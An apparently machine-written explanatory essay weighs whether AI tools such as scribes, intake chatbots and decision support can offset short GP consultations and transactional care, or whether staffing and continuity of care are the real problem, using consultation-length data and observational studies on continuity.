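# Can diagnostic AI make up for short consultations and transactional care in general practice?

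## Short consultations and transactional care

General practice, usually called primary care in the United States, is the part of a health service that people contact first and that looks after them over time. Its doctors are called general practitioners (GPs) in Britain and primary care physicians in the United States. They see patients with all kinds of problems, such as a cough, low mood, diabetes or a lump that is probably harmless. They treat most of these problems themselves and refer the rest to hospital specialists. They work through consultations, which are meetings between a patient and a clinician in person, by phone or by video.

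In many countries, general practice consultations are short, and the patient may well not know the clinician. Some people hope that artificial intelligence can make up for both problems by taking the patient's history, catching what a hurried doctor misses and keeping a record that builds over the years. Others think the real problem is that there are too few doctors and patients have too little chance of seeing the same one twice.

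### How long a consultation lasts

Irving and colleagues (2017) reviewed 178 studies covering 28.5 million consultations with primary care doctors in 67 countries. The average consultation ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries, home to about half the world's people, the latest average was five minutes or less. The reviewers suggest that a consultation shorter than that may amount to little more than prescriptions and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should give it).

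The figures at both extremes may be unreliable. The Bangladeshi figure dates from 1994, and later studies there found 3.8 minutes in 2012 and 2.0 in 2015. The Swedish figure is based on only 48 consultations in 1992. Some of the figures in between are more reliable. Researchers used stopwatches to time 1,135 consultations in China in 2015 and found an average of two minutes. In a large national survey in 2012, American doctors reported that their own consultations averaged about 21 minutes. Still, Irving and colleagues rated only 40% of the studies they reviewed as good. Consultations tended to be longer in countries that spend more on health and have more primary care doctors per head.

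In a newer, broader review, *Global health worker visit time variation*, Murphy, Raza and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern across 422 studies from 81 countries. They estimated that the average visit to a general practitioner lasts 13.4 minutes. Across all kinds of health worker, visits averaged 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 minutes in low-income ones. The low-income figure is based on only four studies, and results across the whole review vary so widely that any global average is at best a rough guide.

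In *Patient-level and practice-level factors associated with consultation duration*, Stevens, Bankhead and colleagues (2017) used records from 316 practices in England for the year to March 2014, and measured the length of a consultation by how long the patient's electronic record stayed open. Face-to-face consultations with a GP averaged 9.24 minutes and telephone ones 5.32. The measure is noisy, since 8.3% of consultations had an apparent length of zero, which can happen when a doctor opens the wrong record or types everything up at the end. Length varied little with the patient. People in the most deprived areas got five seconds less than those in the least deprived, and people over 75 got about half a minute less than those aged 45 to 64, though older patients usually have more wrong with them. Stevens and colleagues think this may mean that patients get similar treatment whatever their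 background, but it fits equally well with a ten-minute slot that fixes the length for everyone.

Official statistics don't quite establish how long general practice appointments now last on average. NHS England's *Appointments in General Practice, August 2026* (2026) counts 29.8 million appointments in that month, 43.7% of them with a GP and 18.6% with a nurse. The underlying data include counts by recorded length, but no headline average. Asked in a parliamentary question for the government's assessment of the average, Kinnock (2026) pointed to the monthly data and gave no number in the written answer *General Practitioners*. The data are also incomplete. NHS England's guide to these statistics, *Appointments in general practice*, explains that one widely used records system measures length from when the clinician marks the patient as sent in to when the clinician marks the patient as gone.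 If the clinician doesn't mark the patient as gone, the appointment has no recorded length. Appointments under one minute or over 60 go into a category for unknown or faulty data, as do video appointments and home visits on that system.

Second-hand figures fill the gap, but their reliability varies. The *Sunday Express* (2023), in *Give GPs waiting list targets like hospitals*, used NHS England data to report that three in 20 appointments last less than five minutes. *NHSE Appointment Data June 2026* (2026), a sheet from Wessex LMCs, which represents local GPs, uses 12.5 minutes per appointment to calculate the hours lost to missed appointments. This figure is an assumption and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

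The trend towards longer consultations is clearer. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported on a study of more than 500 million records from 824 practices. Between 2005 and 2019 the average GP consultation grew by about a third, while the number of consultations per patient fell. The researchers attribute the increase in length mainly to the growing share of people, now almost one in three, who live with several long-term conditions. Irving and colleagues had found a much smaller rise in Britain of 4.2 seconds a year, which would add only about a minute over the same period. However, their series mixes recent computer records with doctors' own estimates from the 1950s. Despite longer consultations, face-to-face GP time per patient peaked at just under 33 minutes a year in 2012 and fell below 30 by 2019. Paperwork and other administration grew from 16.3% of GPs' workload to 29.6%.

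The BMA, the doctors' union, strongly recommends an average of 15 minutes per appointment in its *Safe working in general practice in England guidance* (2026). The national contract sets no length, and many practices still book at ten-minute intervals, which also have to cover writing the notes. The BMA also caps contact with patients at three hours in a half-day session. That is enough time for 18 appointments of ten minutes or 12 of 15 minutes, so each doctor would see a third fewer patients per session after the change. The BMA accepts that most practices would offer fewer appointments.

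In the 2026 national survey, 87% of patients felt that the professional listened to them at their last appointment, according to Healthwatch Milton Keynes' *National GP patient survey* (2026). But it is much harder for patients to judge whether the professional forgot to ask them something.

### Ten minutes and a sore knee

An example morning in NHS England's guide has sixteen patients booked at ten-minute intervals between nine and noon, with one coffee break. Suppose one of them is Colin, a 47-year-old warehouse worker with a sore knee.

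Colin has to walk in, sit down and tell his story. The doctor needs to know when the pain began, whether he fell, whether the knee swells, locks or gives way, what he has taken for it and whether he can still do his job. Then Colin rolls up his trouser leg and the doctor examines the knee, ideally both knees. The doctor explains the problem and agrees a plan with him, with exercises, painkillers and perhaps physiotherapy or a note for his employer. A careful doctor checks his other medicines and asks about stomach problems before suggesting an anti-inflammatory. Finally, the doctor types up the record while Colin puts his coat on or the next patient waits. A competent GP can do all of this in ten minutes, and many do it well.

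Colin's appointment only has time for the problem he came about. He has never had a cholesterol test, and because high cholesterol usually causes no symptoms, he has no reason to raise it. His father had a heart attack at 50, which would make a doctor want the test, but nobody has ever asked him about it and it isn't in his record. Stevens and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each additional problem adds about two minutes to a consultation. That is a fifth of Colin's slot, and other patients are waiting.

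### Transactional care and two kinds of continuity

Longer consultations alone would not fix transactional care, in which each visit is a separate episode aimed at settling one request, whoever provides the care. In *Is transactional care enough?* (2020), the Oxford GP Helen Salisbury describes it from the doctor's side: a patient has a specific need, the doctor diagnoses and treats it or makes a referral, and the medicine is judged by how efficiently this is done. She contrasts this with care built on a relationship, where the medical activity may look similar but trust and knowledge grow over years. She had worked in the same practice since 2002 and was still discovering things about her patients.

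A consultation's length does not determine whether it is transactional. An hour-long check-up with a doctor Colin will never see again is transactional, while eight minutes with one who has known him since his twenties need not be. The Exeter GP Ben Hoban (2026) makes a related point in *Fast food and fast healthcare*, where he compares much of general practice to fast food, even though patients wait a long time for it. He warns against assuming that the only limits are too many patients and too few doctors and minutes.

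Transactional care lacks continuity, which can be relational or informational. Relational continuity means seeing the same clinician repeatedly, so that patient and clinician come to know each other. Informational continuity means that any clinician who sees the patient can find the patient's history in the record. If Colin's usual GP also looked after his father, she may remember his father's heart attack without opening a file. A locum (a temporary stand-in) who meets Colin for the first time can know about it only if someone wrote it down where a clinician with ten minutes will find it. Over years, either kind of continuity can produce a longitudinal history, an account of someone's health that builds up from visit to visit. Software can plausibly help with the record, but it is much less obvious that it can provide the knowledge a clinician and patient gain of each other over repeated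 visits.

### Why appointments look like this

Much of the lack of continuity in general practice follows from demand. NHS England (2026) reported a record 388 million appointments in a year, along with 83 million requests through online forms. Wessex LMCs' *NATIONAL Productivity Overview Jan 2026* (2026) reports about 2,300 patients for each full-time GP. Under this load, practices tend to divide the day into short appointments of equal length and give the next free one to the next caller. In August 2026, 45% of appointments took place on the day of booking, and patients who want to be seen the same day have to see whoever is available.

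*General practice across England*, a report by the London think tank the Institute for Government, shows that total appointments rose by 22.5% between 2019 and 2024, while GP appointments stayed at 2.6 per patient per year. Nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists and other staff supplied nearly all of the increase per patient. Colin may do well to see a physiotherapist about his knee, but he will be seeing one more person who does not know him.

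Funding also encourages short, transactional appointments. An English practice receives much of its income per registered patient, through a weighted formula, so longer appointments bring in no extra money. Practices receive further payments for meeting set targets, which favours care that can be counted. According to the Institute for Government, recent governments ring-fenced much of the new funding for non-GP staff, regardless of what the GPs who own the practices thought they needed. Payment can affect the length of a visit quite directly. Irving and colleagues attribute Australia's steady average of just under 15 minutes to a charge that goes up for 20-minute appointments.

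Practices have grown as well. NHS England's guide lists 6,837 practices for 60.2 million patients in November 2019, or about 8,800 each. The Wessex overview for January 2026 lists roughly 6,000 practices for 63.7 million patients, or over 10,000 each. A bigger practice has more clinicians, so a patient may see a different one each time. Part-time work makes this more likely. Pulse mentions a study that would define full-time work for a GP as six half-day sessions a week, because sessions have become so long. A doctor who is full-time by that definition is still away from the consulting room for four half-days out of ten.

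Continuity also varies with how a practice handles requests. Ge and Clarke (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*, compared English practices that used online request forms heavily with those that used them little. With one type of system, which had a longer form and workflows that varied between practices, patients at high-use practices had 19% lower odds of seeing their preferred GP. With another, which had a shorter free-text form and a single workflow, the trend was towards higher odds. A survey at one point in time cannot prove that the forms caused either result, but the findings suggest that digital access does not always reduce continuity.

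### The tools, and the argument for them

In general practice, "AI" covers several kinds of software, which differ mostly in whether they are used before, during or after the consultation. Many of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can converse, summarise and reason about a case.

When Colin first contacts the practice, a triage tool can read his request and suggest how soon he needs care and from whom. An intake chatbot can then question him before the visit, about the knee and perhaps his family, and pass a summary to the clinician. During the appointment, an AI scribe turns the conversation into a draft note, which the doctor checks and signs. Decision support might suggest a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) or query a prescription during or after the consultation, but the clinician still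 decides. Without any appointment, risk algorithms can search the records of everyone registered with the practice and flag people who may have an unrecognised condition or a high chance of developing one. Doctors call this case finding, and it long predates LLMs.

Advocates of AI argue that short consultations and fragmented care lead to missed findings. A clinician with little time takes a brief history, so Colin's father never comes up. Without that history, nobody orders the blood test. And because Colin comes about his knee one year and a cough the next, and sees different people, nobody sees enough of his history to notice that a man nearing fifty has never had his cholesterol measured. Advocates propose a tool for each problem: scribes to save time, chatbots to take a fuller history, decision support and risk algorithms to catch the finding, and software that keeps and summarises the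 record to connect the visits.

Each of those repairs depends on a separate factual claim, and one claim can be true while the next is false. A scribe may save two minutes that the practice then uses to see a seventeenth patient. A patient may tell a chatbot about the heart attack, but the doctor may have no time to read the chatbot's summary. An algorithm may correctly identify Colin, but he may not open the message asking him to come in for a blood test.

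## The case that AI can repair the short consultation

Some people who think AI can make up for short consultations want an assistant for the doctor, software that writes the notes, checks the doctor's decisions and applies the guidelines to Colin's case. Others want AI to handle the first contact, before Colin meets any clinician. Many advocates want both, but the two uses depend on different things going right.

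### An assistant for the doctor

The American cardiologist Eric Topol made the best-known argument for the assistant in *Deep Medicine* (2019). He argued that health systems could use the efficiency AI brings either to demand more of clinicians or to give the "gift of time" back to patients. He calls the care most patients get now shallow medicine, and told Healthcare IT News that it has very little human contact because time is short.

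Topol returned to the subject in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026). He writes that doctors have become data clerks. They look at the keyboard because the law requires notes, patients sense that the doctor isn't really present, and trust suffers. An AI scribe can write the notes, and the same software can book the blood test, send the prescription, handle the insurer's paperwork and remind the patient to measure his blood pressure. Topol therefore regards this clerical use of AI as humane. A doctor who isn't typing can look at Colin while he talks, and is more likely to pick up something he mentions in passing.

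Luke Allen, who researches primary care at Oxford, thinks decision support could change general practice much more than the scribes that have attracted so much enthusiasm. He makes the case in *GenAI and clinical decision making in general practice* (2026), an editorial in the British Journal of General Practice. ("GenAI" is generative AI, the kind that produces text, such as ChatGPT.) Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, so a patient with four diseases may fall under several that conflict. Allen hopes that AI could reconcile them for that particular patient, using all the published evidence and the whole record, including old letters, blood results and scans. GPs would then "never miss a red flag or rare disease again", a red flag being a symptom that points to something serious. AI might even find problems years before the first symptom, which is what Colin needs. Allen suggests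 that it could soon be "morally indefensible" for a doctor to make clinical decisions without consulting AI.

The moral claim is more plausible than it sounds. Allen cites a review of patient records from 21 English practices and puts clinical errors at 4% of consultations, or about one a day for the average GP. If a cheap tool prevented a quarter of those errors, a doctor would need a good reason not to use it. Topol cites a study of AI Consult, a decision support tool in Nairobi clinics, as evidence that such tools already reduce errors.

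Still, "never" is a hope, and Allen is frank about the risks. An AI scribe once recorded his discussion of a patient's lithium, a mood stabiliser, as one about cutting down on salt, because it had registered the word "sodium". He expects doctors who rely on AI to lose some of their skill. He also cites radiology experiments in which clinicians with AI support could do worse than clinicians or AI alone, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the software suggests. He complains that nobody has yet observed or interviewed GPs to learn what they ask these tools or what they do with the answers.

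In its ten-year health plan for England, *Fit for the future* (2025), the British government promises to make AI a "trusted assistant" for every nurse and doctor, saving them time and supporting their decisions.

### Where the saved minutes go

A scribe can repair the short consultation only if it saves time and that time goes to the patient. The UK government estimates that saving 90 seconds on each appointment would free as much capacity as hiring over 2,000 full-time GPs, and cites local trials in which scribes alone saved that much. According to the government's plan, clinicians spend up to 14% of their consultation time entering data, or up to 84 seconds of a ten-minute slot. Saving 90 seconds would therefore require eliminating practically all of that data entry, or else reducing the time doctors spend on letters and notes afterwards.

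If the 90-second saving is real, it adds up to 27 minutes over a session of 18 patients. The doctor can use that time to give each patient 90 seconds more attention within the same ten minutes or to go home 27 minutes earlier, or the practice can cut the slots to eight and a half minutes and see 21 patients, but the same minutes can't be used for all three.

Ministers tend to promise patients more attention, but the calculations are based on doctors seeing more patients. In Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery*, James Murray, the health secretary, commenting on the latest rollout, spoke of "giving clinicians back more time to spend with patients". The ten-year plan, however, would use the 2,000 GPs' worth of time for more appointments at more convenient times and better continuity for people with complex needs. Its main example is a London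 study in which scribes cut paperwork by 51.7% and each doctor treated 13.4% more patients per shift. More appointments don't make consultations longer, though they may well be the right choice for people who can't get one.

Topol warns that administrators could use AI to push more patients through in less time, which he thinks would destroy the chance to make medicine more humane. He wants clinicians to use their bargaining power together to win longer visits, and to keep those visits for the things that matter while chatbots and remote care take some of the rest. AI can free up time, but his case depends on doctors winning the argument over who gets that time, and in England they would have to do so while patients are queuing for appointments.

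GPs report a third use for the time AI saves them. In focus groups for *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 report by the Nuffield Trust, a London health think tank, they said they spent it mainly on rest and on working less overtime. In the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, one senior GP put the saving from a scribe at "probably a good 60 minutes" of administration a day. Spread over two sessions of 18 patients each, that would be 100 seconds per patient, close to the government's figure. But this is one doctor's guess, and an hour saved in the evening doesn't lengthen Colin's ten-minute consultation unless the practice books longer slots. He may still benefit, since a doctor who got home on time the night before probably listens better.

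Unlike the scribe, decision support uses up time, because somebody has to read the advice, judge whether it is right and act on it. If the advice is to ask Colin about his heart, that opens a second problem, which is likely to take two minutes, more than the 90 seconds the scribe saves. The advice can also be no better than the facts behind it. Unless the software prompts the doctor to ask about Colin's family, it has only a record that describes him as a healthy man of 47 with a sore knee.

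*AI and Primary Care*, a review by Katonai, Arvai and Mesko of 73 studies published up to April 2024, found that earlier tools were often accurate, but awkward design, a poor fit with the working day and a lack of trust kept many of them out of routine use. Today's LLMs are far more capable and much easier to talk to, but doctors' attention is still just as scarce.

### A first contact with no ten-minute limit

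In *AI saves more lives than doctors* (2025), Uppsala University's interview about her book *Dr Bot*, the philosopher and health informatics researcher Charlotte Blease describes asking whether doctors' human limits would remain even in the world's best-funded health system. She concluded that humans are "very limited in some ways in medicine" and that AI therefore has huge promise. If she is right, even a country with all the GPs it wanted would still have a problem that AI might solve.

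Doctors are limited partly by what they know. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, her own summary of the book, Blease reports that a new biomedical article appears every 39 seconds, or over 2,000 a day, and that there are more than 7,000 rare diseases, with about 250 more identified each year. A doctor who has never heard of a patient's disease may do no more good in half an hour than in ten minutes. Unlike software, doctors also get tired, hungry and distracted, and half of those in the United States say they are burned out.

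The argument is strongest for history taking. A GP with ten minutes for Colin's knee does not ask about his father, but an extra question adds almost no work for a chatbot. It can ask every patient about family heart disease, at whatever hour suits them, and spend 25 minutes on the history without keeping anyone else waiting. Patients also don't need to take time off work. Blease cites American figures showing that people give up about two hours for a 20-minute visit.

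She adds that patients may tell a machine more. In 1966 the physician Warner Slack had a hospital patient in Wisconsin give his medical history to a computer, and the man said he liked it better than "the physicians upstairs". According to Blease, later research has found that people tend to talk more to machines, and are readier to disclose embarrassing symptoms and more willing to ask questions. A doctor's authority can discourage this openness, even when the doctor is kind and has plenty of time.

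Blease responds to the objection that chatbots make mistakes by saying that doctors do too, and that we should ask which of them makes fewer. This is a fair standard that people often forget, but it requires comparing them on the same job. She cites a study in which researchers gave a chatbot 50 clinical cases, ten of them rare conditions, and it named nine of the ten rare ones within eight suggestions. Somebody had already gathered the facts in each case, so we can learn a good deal about diagnosis from the study but very little about whether a chatbot can get the facts from Colin.

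Developers' ambitions often leave out history-taking too. Topol quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft on the "quest for medical superintelligence", by which Suleyman means models that, within a couple of years, diagnose better than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline. Such models could still need someone else to take the patient's history. AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, is closer to what Blease has in mind because it questions patients directly.

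The British government wants to use AI when patients first seek care, as well as to assist doctors. It plans a tool in the NHS App called My NHS GP, which will take a patient's description of the problem, ask follow-up questions and direct the patient to self-care, a pharmacy, a GP or a hospital. Another tool, My Companion, will help patients with questions they forgot or felt too embarrassed to raise in person.

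### What Colin would have to tell it

All of this depends on patients giving a machine a full and true account of themselves. It does not require doctors to save any time. Patients may like a machine, or talk to it at length, without giving it such an account. Slack's patient was comfortable, but that doesn't show his history was correct.

Colin doesn't mention his father because he doesn't know that it matters, not because he is embarrassed, and a direct question would deal with that. He would still have to remember that his father had a heart attack, and that it happened at 50 and not 65. Other patients will have reasons to shade their answers, for instance if they suspect that reporting worse pain will get them an earlier appointment. Some of the people with most to tell will find it hardest to tell a chatbot, because they are confused, in distress or not used to typing. Blease herself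 points out that medicine already tends to leave behind the sickest, poorest and oldest people.

Errors also matter more when no clinician is present. Allen could recognise the salt in his notes as nonsense because he had been in the room. Blease mentions a 2024 study in which ChatGPT 4 was far more likely to diagnose men than women with conditions that are equally common in both. A doctor with that bias affects only their own patients, but a chatbot used as the first point of contact for a national health service could apply it to millions. Blease thinks the bias is probably easier to correct in software than in hurried doctors, which may be true if someone checks for it.

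Finally, a chatbot can't bend Colin's knee or take his blood, and someone still has to act on the history, however good it is. But AI at the first contact might spare clinicians the time it takes to ask the questions, and that alone would be worthwhile if patients answer well.

### Who uses these tools now

British GPs who use AI use it mainly as an assistant, most often for paperwork. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025 and found that 25% used generative AI in their clinical work. Of these, 35% used it for notes and 27% to suggest differential diagnoses. According to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), 95% reported no formal training.

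Later in 2025 the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College asked 2,108 GPs whether they used AI tools of any kind, and 28% said they did. Of those users, 57% used AI for notes and 28% for clinical decisions. The second group is about 8% of all the GPs who replied, and the January survey's figure for differential diagnosis was 7%, so perhaps 7% or 8% of British GPs were using AI for the kind of work that Allen thinks matters most. Use was also lower in deprived areas (27%) than in affluent ones (35%), although, according to the government's own plan, the neediest areas have the fewest GPs. These figures are more than a year old, and use has probably risen since.

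American figures are newer and much higher. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 doctors from all specialties used AI at work, double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024, so a form of decision support is spreading quickly there. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) reports an Elation Health survey of primary care clinicians in which daily use rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026. Elation sells software to such practices, so it has an interest in a high number. Yesil adds that clinicians are using the tools to cope with their administrative load rather than to fit in more appointments, much as the British focus groups said.

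Patients' own use of AI is harder to measure. Topol describes people using chatbots to find diagnoses their doctors had missed, get second opinions, enter their laboratory results and prepare for visits. The doctors in the American Medical Association's survey assume that their patients do such things, and mostly don't mind if the questions are general, but a survey of doctors can't measure how many patients do. In England, AI is still the official first contact for only a small number of patients. Global Government Forum reports that the NHS App's triage tool should reach more than 200,000 patients, or about 0.3% of those registered with a practice, within a year of the July 2026 announcement, and every user of the app by April 2028.

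## The case that staffing and continuity are the problem

Some GPs think that using AI, whether as the doctor's assistant or as the patient's first contact, addresses the wrong problem. In their view, general practice works because the doctor knows the patient, and a ten-minute consultation is tolerable when it is their fortieth meeting rather than their first. If AI helps doctors diagnose patients they don't know, those patients will still lack a doctor who knows them, and practices will have less reason to change that. These GPs think patients need enough doctors who stay in one place long enough to know them.

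### What a familiar doctor can do in ten minutes

In *If I Wasn't Here Tomorrow* (2026), the GP Dave Triska recalls a colleague telling him that general practice was measured in years and would end up measured in minutes, like an order from Amazon. He thinks she was right. A GP who had known a patient for years might have a hunch about why they had really come, or notice that their mood was flatter than usual, but hardly any of this went into the notes.

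Salisbury writes that continuity leads to fewer tests, prescriptions and referrals, and to longer lives. In transactional care, by contrast, a doctor counts as good if she ticks the boxes in the national payment scheme, follows the guidelines and stays within her prescribing budget. Salisbury was writing in 2020 and doesn't mention AI, but software can help a doctor do all of these things for a patient she has never met.

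*Continuity of Care Increases Physician Productivity in Primary Care* (Kajaria-Montag, Freeman and Scholtes, 2022) explains why a regular doctor might achieve more in the same appointment. She knows what is normal for the patient, so she can notice changes. GPs told the researchers that they often know at a glance whether a regular patient is seriously ill. Patients who trust her may tell her more and stick to the treatment. She may also feel safe waiting to see how a symptom develops when a doctor who didn't know the patient would order tests.

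The researchers also think a regular doctor has different incentives. If she doesn't sort out Colin's knee today, he will probably come back to her, so she has a reason to get it right and to ask what else is wrong. A doctor who won't see him again can do the minimum and pass him on safely, a habit the psychoanalyst Michael Balint called the "collusion of anonymity". Software might give a stranger some of the regular doctor's knowledge, but not her incentive. A locum who follows a prompt to ask about Colin's heart loses two minutes, and some other doctor gets the benefit.

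This argument applies less well to Colin, however, because he hardly ever sees a doctor. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which patients needed eight consultations with the same GP to have an even chance of feeling that the relationship was deep. At the English average of 2.6 GP appointments a year, that takes about three years if the patient always sees the same doctor. It would take Colin eight years if he went once a year. Engström and colleagues also point out that a doctor who has grown fond of a patient may put off raising a difficult subject, and so delay a diagnosis.

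### Problems for a technician and problems for a relationship

In *Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)* (2026), Amar Rughani, a retired GP in Sheffield, proposes deciding which work to give AI by the type of problem. "Technician-shaped" problems involve defined tasks that can be guided by rules. He would give AI tasks such as transcribing consultations, writing referral letters, checking guidelines and managing chronic disease by protocol. For "relationship-shaped" problems, he thinks AI may be "the wrong tool altogether". For example, a patient may need to feel respected and remembered, or may have symptoms with no straightforward explanation and be hiding something, even from themselves.

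Rughani expects GPs who are fluent with AI to replace those who aren't, and he accepts that some patients would rather talk to a machine, for example about sexual health. He wants doctors to use the time they save on technical work for their relationships with patients. This is close to Topol's "gift of time" and has the same difficulty over who gets the time. Rughani says GPs will have to fight for working conditions that don't leave them so hurried that patients find machines more empathetic.

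The rule is useful for paperwork but harder to apply to patients, because it may not be clear at first what kind of problem they have. Triska writes that when someone keeps coming back about the same niggle, it probably isn't what is bothering them. Colin may therefore need more than a technician, even though his complaint is about his knee.

Salisbury raised a similar objection to a plan that predates today's AI tools. Because GPs are scarce, some people had suggested giving continuity to the patients who need it most and offering everyone else an efficient transaction with a suitable clinician. Salisbury replied that nobody knows who needs continuity most before meeting them, and that in her experience neither age nor the number of diagnoses reliably predicts it. She also suspects that most people want both a prompt appointment and a doctor they know. Her remedy is more GPs in stable practices,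 which would take more money and better support. Stability matters because extra doctors who moved on every year would shorten the queue but wouldn't get to know their patients.

Her argument suggests how better diagnosis could make general practice more transactional. One reason to book Colin with his own doctor is that a stranger is more likely to miss something. If AI makes every clinician safe enough, that reason weakens. A manager can then send each request to whoever is free or cheapest, and waiting times and missed diagnoses may both fall. But doctors would see the same people less often, know less about them and need the software more. Hoban complains that people already talk about "delivering" care as if it were a takeaway meal.

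Kajaria-Montag and colleagues describe a commercial version of this that does not depend on AI. Online companies sell single consultations without a lasting relationship. Where a health service pays a fixed amount per patient, these companies have an incentive to deter people with greater needs, leaving the local practice to care for them.

We don't yet know whether AI will push practices the same way. A practice could equally use software to book Colin with the same doctor each time, and Ge and Clarke's comparison of online request systems suggests that design and workflow matter.

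### Deaths and hospital admissions

Most of the evidence that continuity improves health comes from observational studies, which compare people who happened to have more of it with people who had less. Engström and colleagues reviewed 18 such studies from nine countries, covering more than 15 million patients. They concluded that higher continuity with a GP probably reduces early deaths and hospital admissions by 10–15% each, and emergency department visits by 10–20%. They rated their certainty as moderate, the second highest of four grades. Two of the 18 studies found no link between continuity and the use of health care.

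*Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021), one of the largest studies, linked national records for 4.55 million people, nearly the whole of Norway, where almost everyone is registered with a named GP. People who had had the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying in 2018 than those who had had theirs for one year. Their odds of an emergency admission that year were 28% lower, and their odds of using out-of-hours care were 30% lower.

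Before adjustment, the death rate was higher among long-standing patients, at 1.4%, than among those in their first year with a GP, at 0.7%. But the long-standing patients were 56 on average and the new ones 35, so the comparison needs to be adjusted for age. The benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for everything that matters. They included age, education, country of birth, serious illness and the number of visits to the GP. They did not include smoking or income, and their illness score leaves out psychiatric conditions.

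Sandvik and colleagues argue that continuity causes the benefit because the odds fall steadily as the relationship lengthens. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because patients with longer relationships may also have more settled lives, which could produce the same pattern. To keep a GP for 15 years, a patient usually has to stay in one area, and people who move frequently may do so because they have lost a job or their marriage has ended. The GP has to stay too, and doctors may stay longer in well-run practices. The researchers also excluded 748,058 people who changed GP during 2018. These people were all alive when they changed, so if new patients change GP more often than long-standing ones, leaving them out would make short relationships look more dangerous than they are.

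Illness can also break continuity. Suppose Colin had chest pain and saw four doctors in a month because he couldn't wait for his own. A common measure of continuity is the share of a patient's visits that are with their most-seen doctor, so his score would drop just as his risk of dying rose. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad studied 757,873 older Norwegians in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* (2021), and argue that this measure may overstate the benefit of continuity. They propose supplementing it with a measure based on the GP's service. Eight of the studies in Engström's review measured continuity before the period in which they counted deaths or admissions, which reduces the problem.

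Other biases could hide a real benefit. *Continuity of Care in General Practice in Australia* (2026) found that about a third of Australians who saw a GP regularly had at least 70% of their visits with the same one. This was more common among people who were older, had several conditions or lived in poorer areas, which suggests that patients who keep one doctor tend to be less healthy than those who don't. If researchers don't fully adjust for that difference, continuity will look less useful than it is.

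A randomised trial would settle much of this, but it is hard to assign people to the same doctor for 15 years. The closest alternative is to study what happens when a GP leaves, because the departure usually has little to do with any one patient's health. *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* (2025) found that the chance of a non-emergency hospital stay, about 3% in any quarter, rose by 0.1 percentage points three quarters after the GP left and then fell back. The researchers can't tell whether patients were catching up on referrals they had missed while their GP was cutting back work before leaving. They cite one earlier study that found a similar rise and another that found none in the general population.

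These effects are far smaller than 10–15%, although the comparison isn't exact because a patient who loses one GP can start again with another. Continuity probably improves health, but nobody has established by how much.

### Fewer return visits

The evidence on workload is stronger, though workload is a less important outcome. Kajaria-Montag and colleagues studied 11.3 million face-to-face consultations in 381 English practices between 2007 and 2017. They defined a patient's regular doctor as the one the patient had seen most in the previous two years. When patients saw their regular doctor, they went 18.1% longer before their next visit than when they saw another doctor in the practice. Consultations with the regular doctor were, if anything, slightly shorter.

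Two biases could distort this comparison. People with urgent problems often can't wait for their own doctor and need to come back soon, which makes the regular doctor look better. Sicker people try harder to see their own doctor and also come back soon, which makes the regular doctor look worse. To avoid both biases, the researchers used near-random changes from week to week in how easily a doctor's other patients could see her. These changes affect whether a patient gets an appointment with her, but shouldn't otherwise affect how soon he returns. With this method, the estimated time before the next visit was 18.1% longer for patients who saw their own doctor, close to the 17.0% estimated with ordinary adjustments. It was still about 12% longer among patients who received antibiotics, many of whom probably had urgent problems.

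Patients were less likely to go to an emergency department in the week after seeing their regular doctor, which suggests that the longer gap wasn't because the doctor had put them off. Regular doctors also prescribed more, which doesn't fit Salisbury's claim that continuity means fewer medicines.

Patients who see their own doctor go 18% longer before their next visit, so if every patient who now sees another doctor saw their own, those consultations would lead to roughly 15% fewer visits. No practice could manage that for everyone. Kajaria-Montag and colleagues calculated that demand would have fallen by up to 5.2% if all practices had matched the top tenth, where about three-quarters of consultations were with the regular doctor, and had given priority to the patients who benefit most. They call this an upper bound, because a practice that improves continuity may do worse in other ways.

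Scholtes told Cambridge Judge Business School, where he works, that the gain from continuity is equivalent to 5% more GPs. At 2,300 patients for each full-time GP in England, that would be about 1,400 doctors. The government estimated that using AI tools to save 90 seconds per appointment would be equivalent to over 2,000. Both estimates are best cases, and a practice could pursue both approaches at once, but continuity is comparable to the AI tools even on capacity alone.

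The benefit is much larger for older patients, with the gap between visits growing by 6.8% for people aged 18 to 25 and by 22.7% for those over 85. This partly answers Salisbury's objection to choosing who gets continuity, since age does predict who will gain, at least on average and as measured by return visits. Practices could have cut demand by 2.7% without offering more continuity, by giving it to the patients who benefit most. Colin would not have been in the data, because the study included only people with at least three consultations in the previous two years.

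### Why patients stopped seeing the same doctor

Continuity of care in England was falling long before doctors had chatbots. Kajaria-Montag and colleagues report that the share of patients who could see their preferred doctor at least most of the time fell from 77% in 2009 to 45% ten years later. Over almost the same period, the number of GPs in the UK fell from 67 to 60 per 100,000 people. Practices also grew, and more GPs worked part time.

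Nada Khan, a GP and researcher in Exeter, writes in *Rebuilding the relational core of general practice* (2025) that one in three licensed GPs in England no longer works in NHS general practice. Some practices fill the gaps with locums and remote consultations.

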